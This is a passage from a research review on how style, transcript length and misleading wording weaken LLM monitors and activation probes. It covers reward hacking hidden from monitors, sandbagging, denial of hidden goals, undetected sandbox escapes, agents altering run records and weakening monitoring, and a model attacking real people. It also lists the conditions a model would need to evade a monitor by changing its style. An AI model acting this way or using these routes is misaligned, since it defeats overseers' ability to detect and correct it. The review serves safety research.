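The direction of the effect could also differ. Confident reasoning makes success look more likely, but an agent that sounds certain while deleting files might look either authorised or reckless. Instructions also matter, and the judges in *Gaming the Judge* were asked neutrally to decide between success and failure, while developers often tell a monitor to be suspicious and let it give a graded score. A 5-to-10-point rise in false successes therefore can't be converted into a number of missed cases of sabotage.

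*Gaming the Judge* and the studies of safety verdicts, peer review and call centres did not test misbehaviour monitors. Yan and colleagues did test one, but their rewrites may have removed evidence. These results make it plausible that tone affects misbehaviour monitors, but they don't show how large the effect is. A further question is whether an agent could choose its style to exploit this effect.

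### Long transcripts

A transcript's length can also change a monitor's verdict on the same harmful action. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) that current models miss far more harmful actions in the longer transcripts.

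Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested as monitors on transcripts in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall. They missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work were added before the original transcripts. Their instructions resembled those that Anthropic uses for its automated offline monitoring.

The researchers adjusted the instructions until each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the false positive rate precisely, so they trust comparisons between lengths for the same model more than comparisons between models. Without exact false positive rates at each length, it is also unclear how many missed cases a lower threshold would catch.

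Detection was worst when the action fell in the middle. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before it and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. More reasoning usually helped the other models too, though GPT-5.4 did not improve when all the harmless work came before the action.

The monitors seem to miss the dangerous action rather than treat length as a sign of safety, since they could identify obvious attacks when the transcript stopped immediately afterwards. This problem is therefore probably different from a preference for a certain tone. It also differs from the effect that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured, where a reply used more words to say the same thing, whereas here the extra text describes other work and the dangerous action is a tiny part of the transcript.

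Checking a run more often helped because the monitor could then see the action while it was still recent. Reminders after each tool call also helped with obvious attacks, but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens of harmless work on either side. Martin and Roger then trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts containing simple artificial attacks. It became much better at finding similar attacks, but did not improve significantly on the subtler firewall cases.

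Longer transcripts hurt some monitors but not others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, which are much shorter than Martin and Roger's. Two of them, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points between the shortest and the longest. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Nothing in the two models' short-session results predicted the drop, so an operator would have to test each monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it will read.

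## Do probes that read a model's internals avoid the problem?

Probes also depend on wording, but the best recent ones can sometimes tell a lie from an honest statement when the words are identical. A probe reads activations instead of text, so in principle it could respond to what the model is doing regardless of wording. But Karne found that monitors reading Gemma's activations missed indirect requests, as the text guards did.

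### How a linear probe works

The simplest and most common kind is the linear probe. Developers run labelled texts through a model and record the activations at one layer, which form a long list of numbers, *x*. The probe's score is a weighted sum,

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* contains one weight for each number and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies.

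Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, find the weights by logistic regression, the standard method. It chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ *s*(*x*ᵢ))) + *λ*‖*w*‖²,

where *y*ᵢ is +1 if example *i* shows the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. The first term is small when the examples of the behaviour have high scores and the others have low ones. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit the quirks of a few examples, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to harm or deception. The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of activations.

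Each token in a reply has its own activations. Some probes read only the last token's activations, while others score every token and average the scores.

### Why people hoped for a detector of intent

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring a model's outputs is not enough, because the outputs may look harmless while the model's internal reasoning is misaligned. They trained one of their probes on pairs of examples, one with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive.

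*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how this design tries to isolate intent. Both examples in a pair have the same reply, such as a statement about the blue whale, and the probe stops reading before the fact is complete. It therefore can't tell the examples apart by the reply's wording or truth. The resulting probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that looked nothing like its training data, such as detecting concealed insider trading.

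But the activations over the reply depend on all the text before it, including whether the instruction contained the word "honest" or "deceptive". Apollo Research, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the probe, acknowledged that it may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself.

### How style gets into the direction

Suppose a model's activations contain one feature for harm and another for bluntness. In the training data, harmful texts average 2 on harm and 3 on bluntness, and harmless texts average −2 and −3. If the rest of the variation is equal in all directions, the best linear probe points from the average harmless text towards the average harmful one, so its score is

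2 × harm + 3 × bluntness.

| Text | Harm | Bluntness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and blunt | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Harmless and gentle | −2 | −3 | −13 |
| Harmful and gentle | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| Harmless and blunt | −2 | 3 | 5 |

The training data contains only the first two kinds of text, and the probe separates them easily. On the other two kinds, it scores the harmless text as more harmful than the harmful one. The activations contain a good harm feature, but the probe also relies on bluntness because bluntness distinguished the two classes in training. If half the texts in each class had been blunt and half gentle, average bluntness would have been the same in both classes, and the probe's weight on it would have fallen to zero.

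Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found something similar in probes for harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. But simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate on the same task, so high accuracy did not require understanding harm.

The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When the language model reworded the requests, the probes wrongly flagged only 0% to 17% of them. The content was harmless both times, so the original phrasing had caused most of the errors.

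The recovery may reflect a weakness in the probes, because a probe that passes anything in unfamiliar phrasing will also pass reworded harmless requests. Wang and colleagues' probes did tend to pass unfamiliar text. When trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on two others, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests. These results use a fixed threshold, so a different threshold might have caught more.

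Alarming words also misled the probes. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the text guards in Karne's study flagged at most 4%, although the guards' thresholds came from a different procedure.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger effect. Probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0, but it fell below 0.10 after the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label. Chance is 0.5, so the ranking had reversed, and harmful text scored higher than harmless text in fewer than one pair in ten. Multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC above 0.90, but an operator would need labelled examples to know that the ranking was reversed.

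The reversal shows that the probe's direction was badly wrong for the edited texts, much as in the bluntness example, but not that the model's activations lacked information about harm. Some of the removed words may also have been part of the substance. The study's other test avoids that problem by pairing harmful and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes had weaknesses on that test too.

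The same confusion can affect probes for other properties. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is taking a test. When the researchers partly separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

### Removing the text that reveals the behaviour

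In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo and colleagues studied probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. When they filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and chains of thought, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the setting.

They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89.

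These results show that the probes relied on text, but not necessarily on style. Text can be real evidence of sandbagging, such as an instruction to underperform or a remark in the chain of thought about choosing a wrong answer on purpose. The probes added little when nothing in the text revealed the behaviour, which is a practical concern because that is when people most want them.

The trained models are hard to interpret, though. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives evidence that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If training teaches a model to give wrong answers without representing the right ones, there may be no hidden knowledge for a probe to find.

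*AgentDecept* (2026) also shows that a probe can do well with text alone. The researchers ran transcripts of Gemini agents working under pressure through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, even though it had no access to Gemini's internals and could only detect what GLM's activations represented about the transcript. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a probe has read the deceiving model's intentions.

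The probe was also much less useful as an alarm than you would expect from its AUROC. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when it raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the false alarm rate was 1%.

### Sarcasm and recited lies

A false statement is not always deceptive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on replies that were false or about deception but were not meant to fool the user. One probe was trained on the pairs of instructions, and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie.

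In one test, the model completed facts sarcastically, and in another it played a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In a third, it was asked to recite a line in a rehearsal, such as a student's false excuse for late work. The two probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the replies on these tests and a counterfactual one. They did much better, flagging fewer than 36%, when the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a story, or spoke as an alien new to Earth.

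In the oddest result, the model answered as a 14th-century peasant, and the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies while the instruction probe flagged only 4%. Both probes read the same model's activations on the same replies, so the activations can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is the probes' training data.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false content or the topic of deception, and can't distinguish a lie from a line in a play. The evidence for that is good, but it is less clear that the probes were responding to tone. A human reader can tell from the tone of a sarcastic reply that the speaker doesn't mean it, so a probe that flags the reply has failed to use the tone. Reciting a statement changes its purpose but not its words. The tests are therefore evidence against the claim that the probes detect intent, but they don't show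 that style misled the probes.

False content can't be the whole explanation either, because the probes flagged the translated and paraphrased lies less often. In the examples given, those replies also contained honest commentary, such as a remark that the new version kept the original meaning. The probes averaged their scores over the whole reply, so the commentary may have diluted the signal. The researchers limit their conclusion to these probes and this model.

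### Does the importance of the prompt point to intent?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that instruction-pair probes detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the replies, and the layer and tokens that each probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the facts explained only 2.5%, the layer 2.7% and the tokens 0.6%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

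They reason that changing the facts changes only the content, while changing the instructions changes the type of deceptive intent. Since the instructions matter far more, they conclude that the probes must be detecting intent.

That inference goes too far, because different instructions also contain different words. A probe that had learned to recognise traces of those words would produce the same result, depending heavily on the instructions and very little on the facts. The small effect of the facts does rule out a dependence on the subject of the reply, but it doesn't show whether the probe responds to the intent behind an instruction or to its wording.

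Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and generated a test set for each type, worded differently from the training instructions. For 8 of the 16 types, the matched probe was among the best three on its own test set, compared with about three expected by chance. It also beat the general-purpose probe for 12 types. The probes had therefore picked up something specific to each type beyond the exact wording of the instructions. But many probes did well on several of the test sets, which suggests that they largely shared one signal.

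The general-purpose probe still made familiar errors, such as flagging harmless fiction. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions favoured protecting the company, and truthfully answered a question about known software problems. The general probe flagged the honest answer, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. On one set of questions about known facts, the general probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, while the best specialised probe reached 0.697.

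Using the test results to choose the best specialised probe for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. A single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721, so an operator who doesn't know which type of deception to expect would gain much less.

### The same denial, true or false

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a probe can use information that isn't in the text. The study used versions of one language model that had been further trained to have different hidden goals and to deny them. Two versions could deny the same goal in the same way when only one of them was lying. With the chain of thought removed, a monitor that read only the text would have no way to tell which one. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest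 denials.

This seems to contradict Gao's argument that activations add no information for someone who already has the text. But Gao's argument assumes a fixed model. Activations depend on the model's weights, *θ*, as well as on what it has read, *O*:

*A* = *f*(*O*, *θ*).

Training puts a hidden goal in a model's weights. When two models read the same text, any difference in their activations comes from their weights, so activations can contain information about which goal a model has. An observer with only the text lacks that information, so probes could in principle detect what the observer can't.

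The probe had been trained on a different kind of falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a collection of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether the model's final reply contradicted information it had. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge was enough to identify a false reply, so the labels didn't depend on guesses about a model's hidden beliefs. The collection had equal numbers of honest and false examples and controlled for length and number of messages.

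Their method also guards against some effects of style. After the reply to be judged, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score is the difference,

*c* = *s*("Yes") − *s*("No").

The effect of a gentle tone earlier in the transcript cancels out only if the tone raises both answers' scores by the same amount.

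Across eight models with hidden goals, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. This test is slightly weaker than the matched denials because it compares each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it doesn't have, so the two groups of questions differ in subject. *Did you lie?* had found probes ineffective on seven of the same eight models, but Hollinsworth and colleagues used different training data and more complex probes, so several things could explain their success.

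The model with an AUROC of 0.63 was trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers present evidence that, when questioned, it may not have believed it had that goal. AUROC rose to 0.93 after they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation. Another model promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its lies to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model may not represent itself as having the goal at all. If so, a probe would have little to detect until the model is in the circumstances that bring out the behaviour.

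A much simpler method did about as well without training a probe. The researchers compared how likely the model was, when asked, to admit a falsehood with how likely it was to deny one. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. The method requires access to the model's probabilities for each answer, because the model may still answer with a denial. The result suggests that the information was fairly easy to extract.

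Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents carrying out hidden tasks. On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on one large agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a strong text monitor did. But the text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the probes read activations that reflected the instruction to pursue the hidden task. Steps from before the hidden task began counted as harmless, so a probe that merely detected the instruction would have raised false alarms. Even so, the probes had information that the monitors lacked, so we can't infer much from their lead about which method depends less on wording.

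### Misleading words in ordinary requests

Choo and colleagues directly tested whether probes can resist misleading vocabulary, though on a task unrelated to deception or harm. Their probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether the model must process that information, and whether the request changes anything in the world. They compared the probes with two classifiers based on words and phrases and one based on sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's general meaning as a list of numbers.

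They then wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One includes the number needed to answer it but also mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which wrongly suggests checking live inventory. The ranges below cover probes on four models and the three text classifiers.

| Share of requests with all three properties right | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 93–95% | 58–62% |
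| Text classifiers | 83–86% | 36–39% |

All the methods got worse, but the probes kept more of their accuracy. How well a probe resists misleading words depends on the property it detects. On Llama 3.1, the probe for whether a request changes anything was still right on 97% of the requests designed to mislead it, but the probe for whether information needs processing was right on only 67%.

The activations evidently contained information that the text classifiers had not extracted. This information need not go beyond the text, since a careful reader could work out all the answers from the request alone. The experiment also didn't compare the probes with a large language model given plenty of room to reason. It supports only the modest claim that a probe can do more than count words.

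*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that a linear direction could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, using 100 labelled examples of each. This is further evidence that activations contain a usable signal. But separating the classes doesn't by itself show that the signal is intent, because Wang and colleagues' word counters also separated their two classes.

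### Is narrow training data to blame?

According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes fail when style changes because their training data is too narrow, not because of their design. The paper's probes, trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data but did far worse when the style changed. After training on more varied styles, they reached average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

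According to an online summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the eight styles included pirate talk, slang, formal academic prose and sarcasm. The original probes averaged 0.759 across them on a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.485, about chance, on one with 27 billion. The researchers then trained new probes with four of the styles added to the data and tested them on the other four.

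This strongly supports the claim as far as style is concerned. The probes were still linear and the models were the same, so the activations must have contained the signal all along. The same recovery follows from the arithmetic of the bluntness example, because a style that is equally common in both classes no longer helps to separate them. The probes also succeeded on unseen styles, so they had not merely memorised the four new ones.

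It is less certain what the recovered signal represents. The "deceptive" examples came from system prompts that told the model to lie, but according to the summary, the model answered correctly anyway in 29% to 41% of these examples. An AUROC near 1 on such data suggests that the probe was detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model lied. Adding pirate talk to both classes would make the probe better at detecting that instruction in pirate talk, but wouldn't help it distinguish being told to lie from intending to lie.

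More varied styles also don't fix another failure. The study found that probes trained on one kind of deception transferred poorly to others, which it attributes to differences in how the model represents them. A wider range of deceptive situations might help, but the experiment with styles didn't test that. The experiment also reports AUROC, so it is unclear how many lies the improved probes would catch at a false alarm rate low enough for practical use.

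*Telling FIBS* partly tests whether a probe's design matters, because it trained four designs on the same data. On most of the larger models, their AUROCs for detecting hidden tasks were within 0.05 of one another, which fits the claim that the data matters more. On Kimi K3, however, the simple linear design reached 0.89, while two designs that combined information across many tokens and layers reached 0.98, so the linear probe's limits clearly mattered there. Results also kept improving with more training data, but every sample drew on the same 28 families of transcripts, so this shows that more examples help but doesn't test whether greater variety does.

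A probe can also improve without any new training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* breaks activations into separate directions and examines which ones transfer to new kinds of deception. The directions a probe weights most heavily appear to represent surface features of its training data, while the ones that transfer represent the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. The researchers had a language model pick the directions that looked transferable, and trained probes on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

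## Could a monitored model escape notice by changing its style?

There is little evidence so far that a model can deliberately change its style to escape notice. Current models control the wording of their reasoning poorly, though newer ones are better at leaving things out when told to. But a model's style can get it past a monitor even if neither the model nor its developers intended it.

In most tests of judges and probes, researchers chose the style. In real use, the monitored model writes the text, and its style could start to earn favorable ratings from the monitor in three ways. A new model may happen to write differently from the old one, training may reward text that monitors rate favorably, or a model may deliberately change its style to avoid detection.

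### A new model that writes differently

If an operator switches to a model with a gentler writing style and leaves the monitor's threshold unchanged, the monitor may miss more harmful transcripts, even if the new model misbehaves no more often. The new model isn't reacting to the monitor, so a test for deceptive intent would find nothing.

New models sometimes write differently. Safety researchers say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports test results from AISI that fit this description (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Without writing down any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had previously tested was about 6 minutes.

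The ability to reason without a chain of thought may come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at it when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect.

Writing less is a bigger change than writing in a gentler tone, because it removes evidence. Astra shows that a new model can give monitors less to read, but it doesn't show that a change of tone has caused monitors to miss misbehaviour.

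A model may also habitually reason its way to reassuring conclusions. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the evaluation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

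Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. It isn't clear that the model meant to mislead anyone, but a monitor would read the same text either way. The claim that nobody real will be hurt is a matter of substance, but calm, orderly reasoning may make it more persuasive, even without any intent to deceive.

### When training rewards text that the monitor likes

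Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and whatever earns a high reward becomes more likely. Suppose developers train a coding agent this way and subtract a penalty of 0.5 whenever a monitor flags its transcript:

reward = task score − 0.5 × (1 if flagged, 0 if not).

An honest attempt scores 0.6 on average. Cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the tests, scores 1.

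| What the agent does | Task score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheats, and the monitor notices | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats, and the monitor misses it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than cheating that the monitor notices, as the developers wanted, but cheating that the monitor misses earns the most. The agent's style can change in response even if the agent never works out these incentives. Its reasoning varies between attempts, and the monitor happens to flag some versions less often. Training makes those versions more likely, and after many rounds the agent writes that way by default.

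If the monitor relies on style, training could easily lead the agent to change its tone instead of giving up the cheat, because changing tone doesn't lower its task score, while giving up the cheat lowers it by 0.4. If the monitor judged only the agent's actions, the agent would gain nothing by changing its prose.

Google measured something similar in a small training run that put pressure on a model's reasoning text and was not part of any production model. The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses the run for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2%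 to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the decline, but it comes from a single small run. The decline also mixes substance with style, because the reasoning may leave out a hack or only describe it in other words. The rise in unmentioned hacks suggests that much of the change was omission, though the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

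This is why some developers try not to put such pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes reasoning text as a space where a model can express itself freely and as thinking that helps it reach its answer. If training doesn't reward the reasoning for sounding good, the model is less likely to write it to impress a reader. OpenAI says it does not apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the chance to monitor reasoning "new and fragile", partly because it depends on development decisions like this one.

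### What a deliberate change of style would require

A model that wanted to escape notice by changing its style would need all of the following to be true:

1. The monitor's verdict depends on style.
2. The model can control the style of the text that the monitor reads.
3. The model knows which style lowers its score.
4. Its work does not suffer from the effort.
5. Its actions do not give it away.

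The plan can't be more likely to succeed than the least likely of these conditions. The model would also need a motive. According to the researchers who built the main test of control over reasoning, current models seem to have little reason to hide anything from monitors.

The first condition holds for some LLM judges, but it is still unclear how much tone affects misbehaviour monitors. Researchers have tested the second condition most directly.

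### How well can models control their reasoning?

CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the wording or content of its own chain of thought. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (2026), Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, working with OpenAI, introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It has 14,076 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The problems include difficult exam questions, tool use and repairs to real software.

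The instructions fall into three groups.

| Group | Example | What the instruction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome" | Vocabulary, and perhaps content |
| Addition | Add a given word to each sentence | Adds text but no new argument |
| Stylistic modification | Use only lowercase letters | Appearance only |

Writing in lowercase letters changes only the style. Avoiding a word is harder to classify, because a model can use a synonym, which changes the style, or drop the idea, which changes the content. None of these examples requires a calmer, more polite or more confident tone, so CoT-Control is only indirect evidence about the kind of style that has swayed judges.

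OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 reasoning models followed the instructions in only 0.1% to 15.4% of their reasoning traces. The later conference version, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like the one about "chromosome" only 5% of the time. The March summary gave its compliance as 2.7% in reasoning and 61.9% in final answers.

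The gap between reasoning and answers suggests that the models understood what to do. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, although the gain tapered off at the largest sizes. Control fell when models reasoned for longer or worked on harder problems. It also fell with reinforcement learning. In one small open model trained on mathematics, compliance dropped more than tenfold during training. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues also found lower control after reasoning training in four model families.

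Part of the effect of length may be simple arithmetic. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each sentence, and the slips are independent, its chance of getting through *n* sentences without one is

0.99ⁿ,

which is about 37% for 100 sentences and less than 0.01% for 1,000. One forbidden word is enough to fail the whole trace. A monitor may not be so strict about tone, since a transcript that is mostly calm could still get a lower score despite a few alarming sentences. Low compliance on CoT-Control might therefore make models look less able to influence a monitor than they are.

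Chen, McCarthy and colleagues argue the opposite. Their tasks are very simple, they say, so a model that can't avoid one word is unlikely to manage the more complex control needed to hide a harmful task. A reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong replied that tests of covert tasks are closer to the real threat, and that success on one of them had risen from 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests measure everything a model does to avoid detection, including its choice of actions, so the rise can't be attributed to better control of reasoning, but it is still a reason not to rely on CoT-Control alone.

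Giving models a reason to exercise control made only a small difference. Telling them they were being monitored or evaluated raised compliance by up to 4 percentage points. An automatic search for better prompts helped on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

### Is control improving?

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase CoT controllability, as can training on text generated by other models. Both findings complicate the encouraging results from March. The clearest evidence for a decrease in controllability came from one small model trained on mathematics, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but describes controllability as an imperfect proxy for how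 easily models can be monitored.

Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before CoT-Control existed, has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model. Models could therefore already exceed the highest score in the March tests, and control has not simply risen with each new release.

AISI's tests found improvement in one kind of control. In May 2026, the institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how oversight might erode that drew on 25 expert interviews. By 2 December, when Taylor and colleagues published their results for AISI, many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

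In the test of control, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. CoT-Control also found that control is harder over longer reasoning, while the improvement between generations is newer evidence.

The main limit is that the models were following explicit instructions, so the test measured what they can do when asked. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out on their own in ordinary use. Without an instruction, a model would also have to decide to hide something and choose what to hide.

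The test also concerned content rather than style, and that difference may matter a good deal. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that models with more control over the style of their reasoning and over what they added to it tended to be easier to monitor, while models better at leaving things out were often harder. Control over tone may just reflect skill at following instructions. The ability to leave out the incriminating part is a more direct problem, and even a monitor that ignored style completely would miss the omitted reasoning.

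According to *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), greater control over a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to a monitor, even when nobody has trained the model to evade monitoring.

### Does the model know what the monitor wants?

Models increasingly suspect that someone is checking on them. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

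A model may suspect that it is being monitored without knowing which tone would earn a better score. The same cue can raise one judge's score and lower another's, as apologies did in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, so a model that guessed could make itself look worse. Most offline monitors also give the agent no feedback, so it can't learn from its mistakes. Training against a monitor removes this obstacle because the reward reflects which tone scores better, whether or not the model could state it.

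Writing less is a simpler response because the model doesn't need to know which styles the monitor favors. It is unclear why OpenAI's agents wrote less. They may have been withholding information, or the mention of a monitor may have prompted a more formal, concise style.

### Would the work suffer?

Keeping up a style takes effort that might otherwise go into the task. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues found that a model's reasoning was harder to control when the model needed it to answer correctly than on easy problems it could solve without writing anything down. They tested this only on Claude models, which they say are too few for a clear conclusion.

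If the pattern holds more widely, the protection is strongest for long, difficult tasks. It would shrink as models learn to do more without the written reasoning that exposes their thinking to the monitor. A problem that once required pages of working may now need none. GPT-6 Astra's results on 40-minute problems suggest that this is already happening in mathematics, though a competition problem is very different from a week of covert work inside a company's systems.

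### Would the actions give it away?

A model that changes its tone still makes the same tool calls. If an agent copies a customer database to an outside server, a monitor that checks the commands can see this however pleasantly the agent describes its work. Style helps the agent only if the monitor gives more weight to the prose than to the actions, or if the actions are ambiguous and the reasoning is the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail in the second case.

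Monitoring actions is not a complete safeguard either. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach and do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

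The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If the model refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Style played no part in those escapes, because the monitor never read the prose. An agent whose actions are inconspicuous may therefore not need to disguise its writing, at least from a monitor of this kind. If an agent's plan takes many unusual steps, a gentle tone would do little to hide them from a monitor that checks each one.

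According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reports that its agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. This is reassuring about the agents that OpenAI caught, but an agent that had disguised its reasoning well would have been less likely to be caught.

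## What makes a monitor less dependent on style?

The best-supported remedy is to train a monitor on examples in which every style appears in both harmful and harmless text. This has worked well for text guards, though it has caused some additional false alarms. Much less evidence supports the remedies that would suit LLM monitors, such as rewriting a transcript in neutral prose or checking an agent's claims against its actions.

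### Relabelling the tweets

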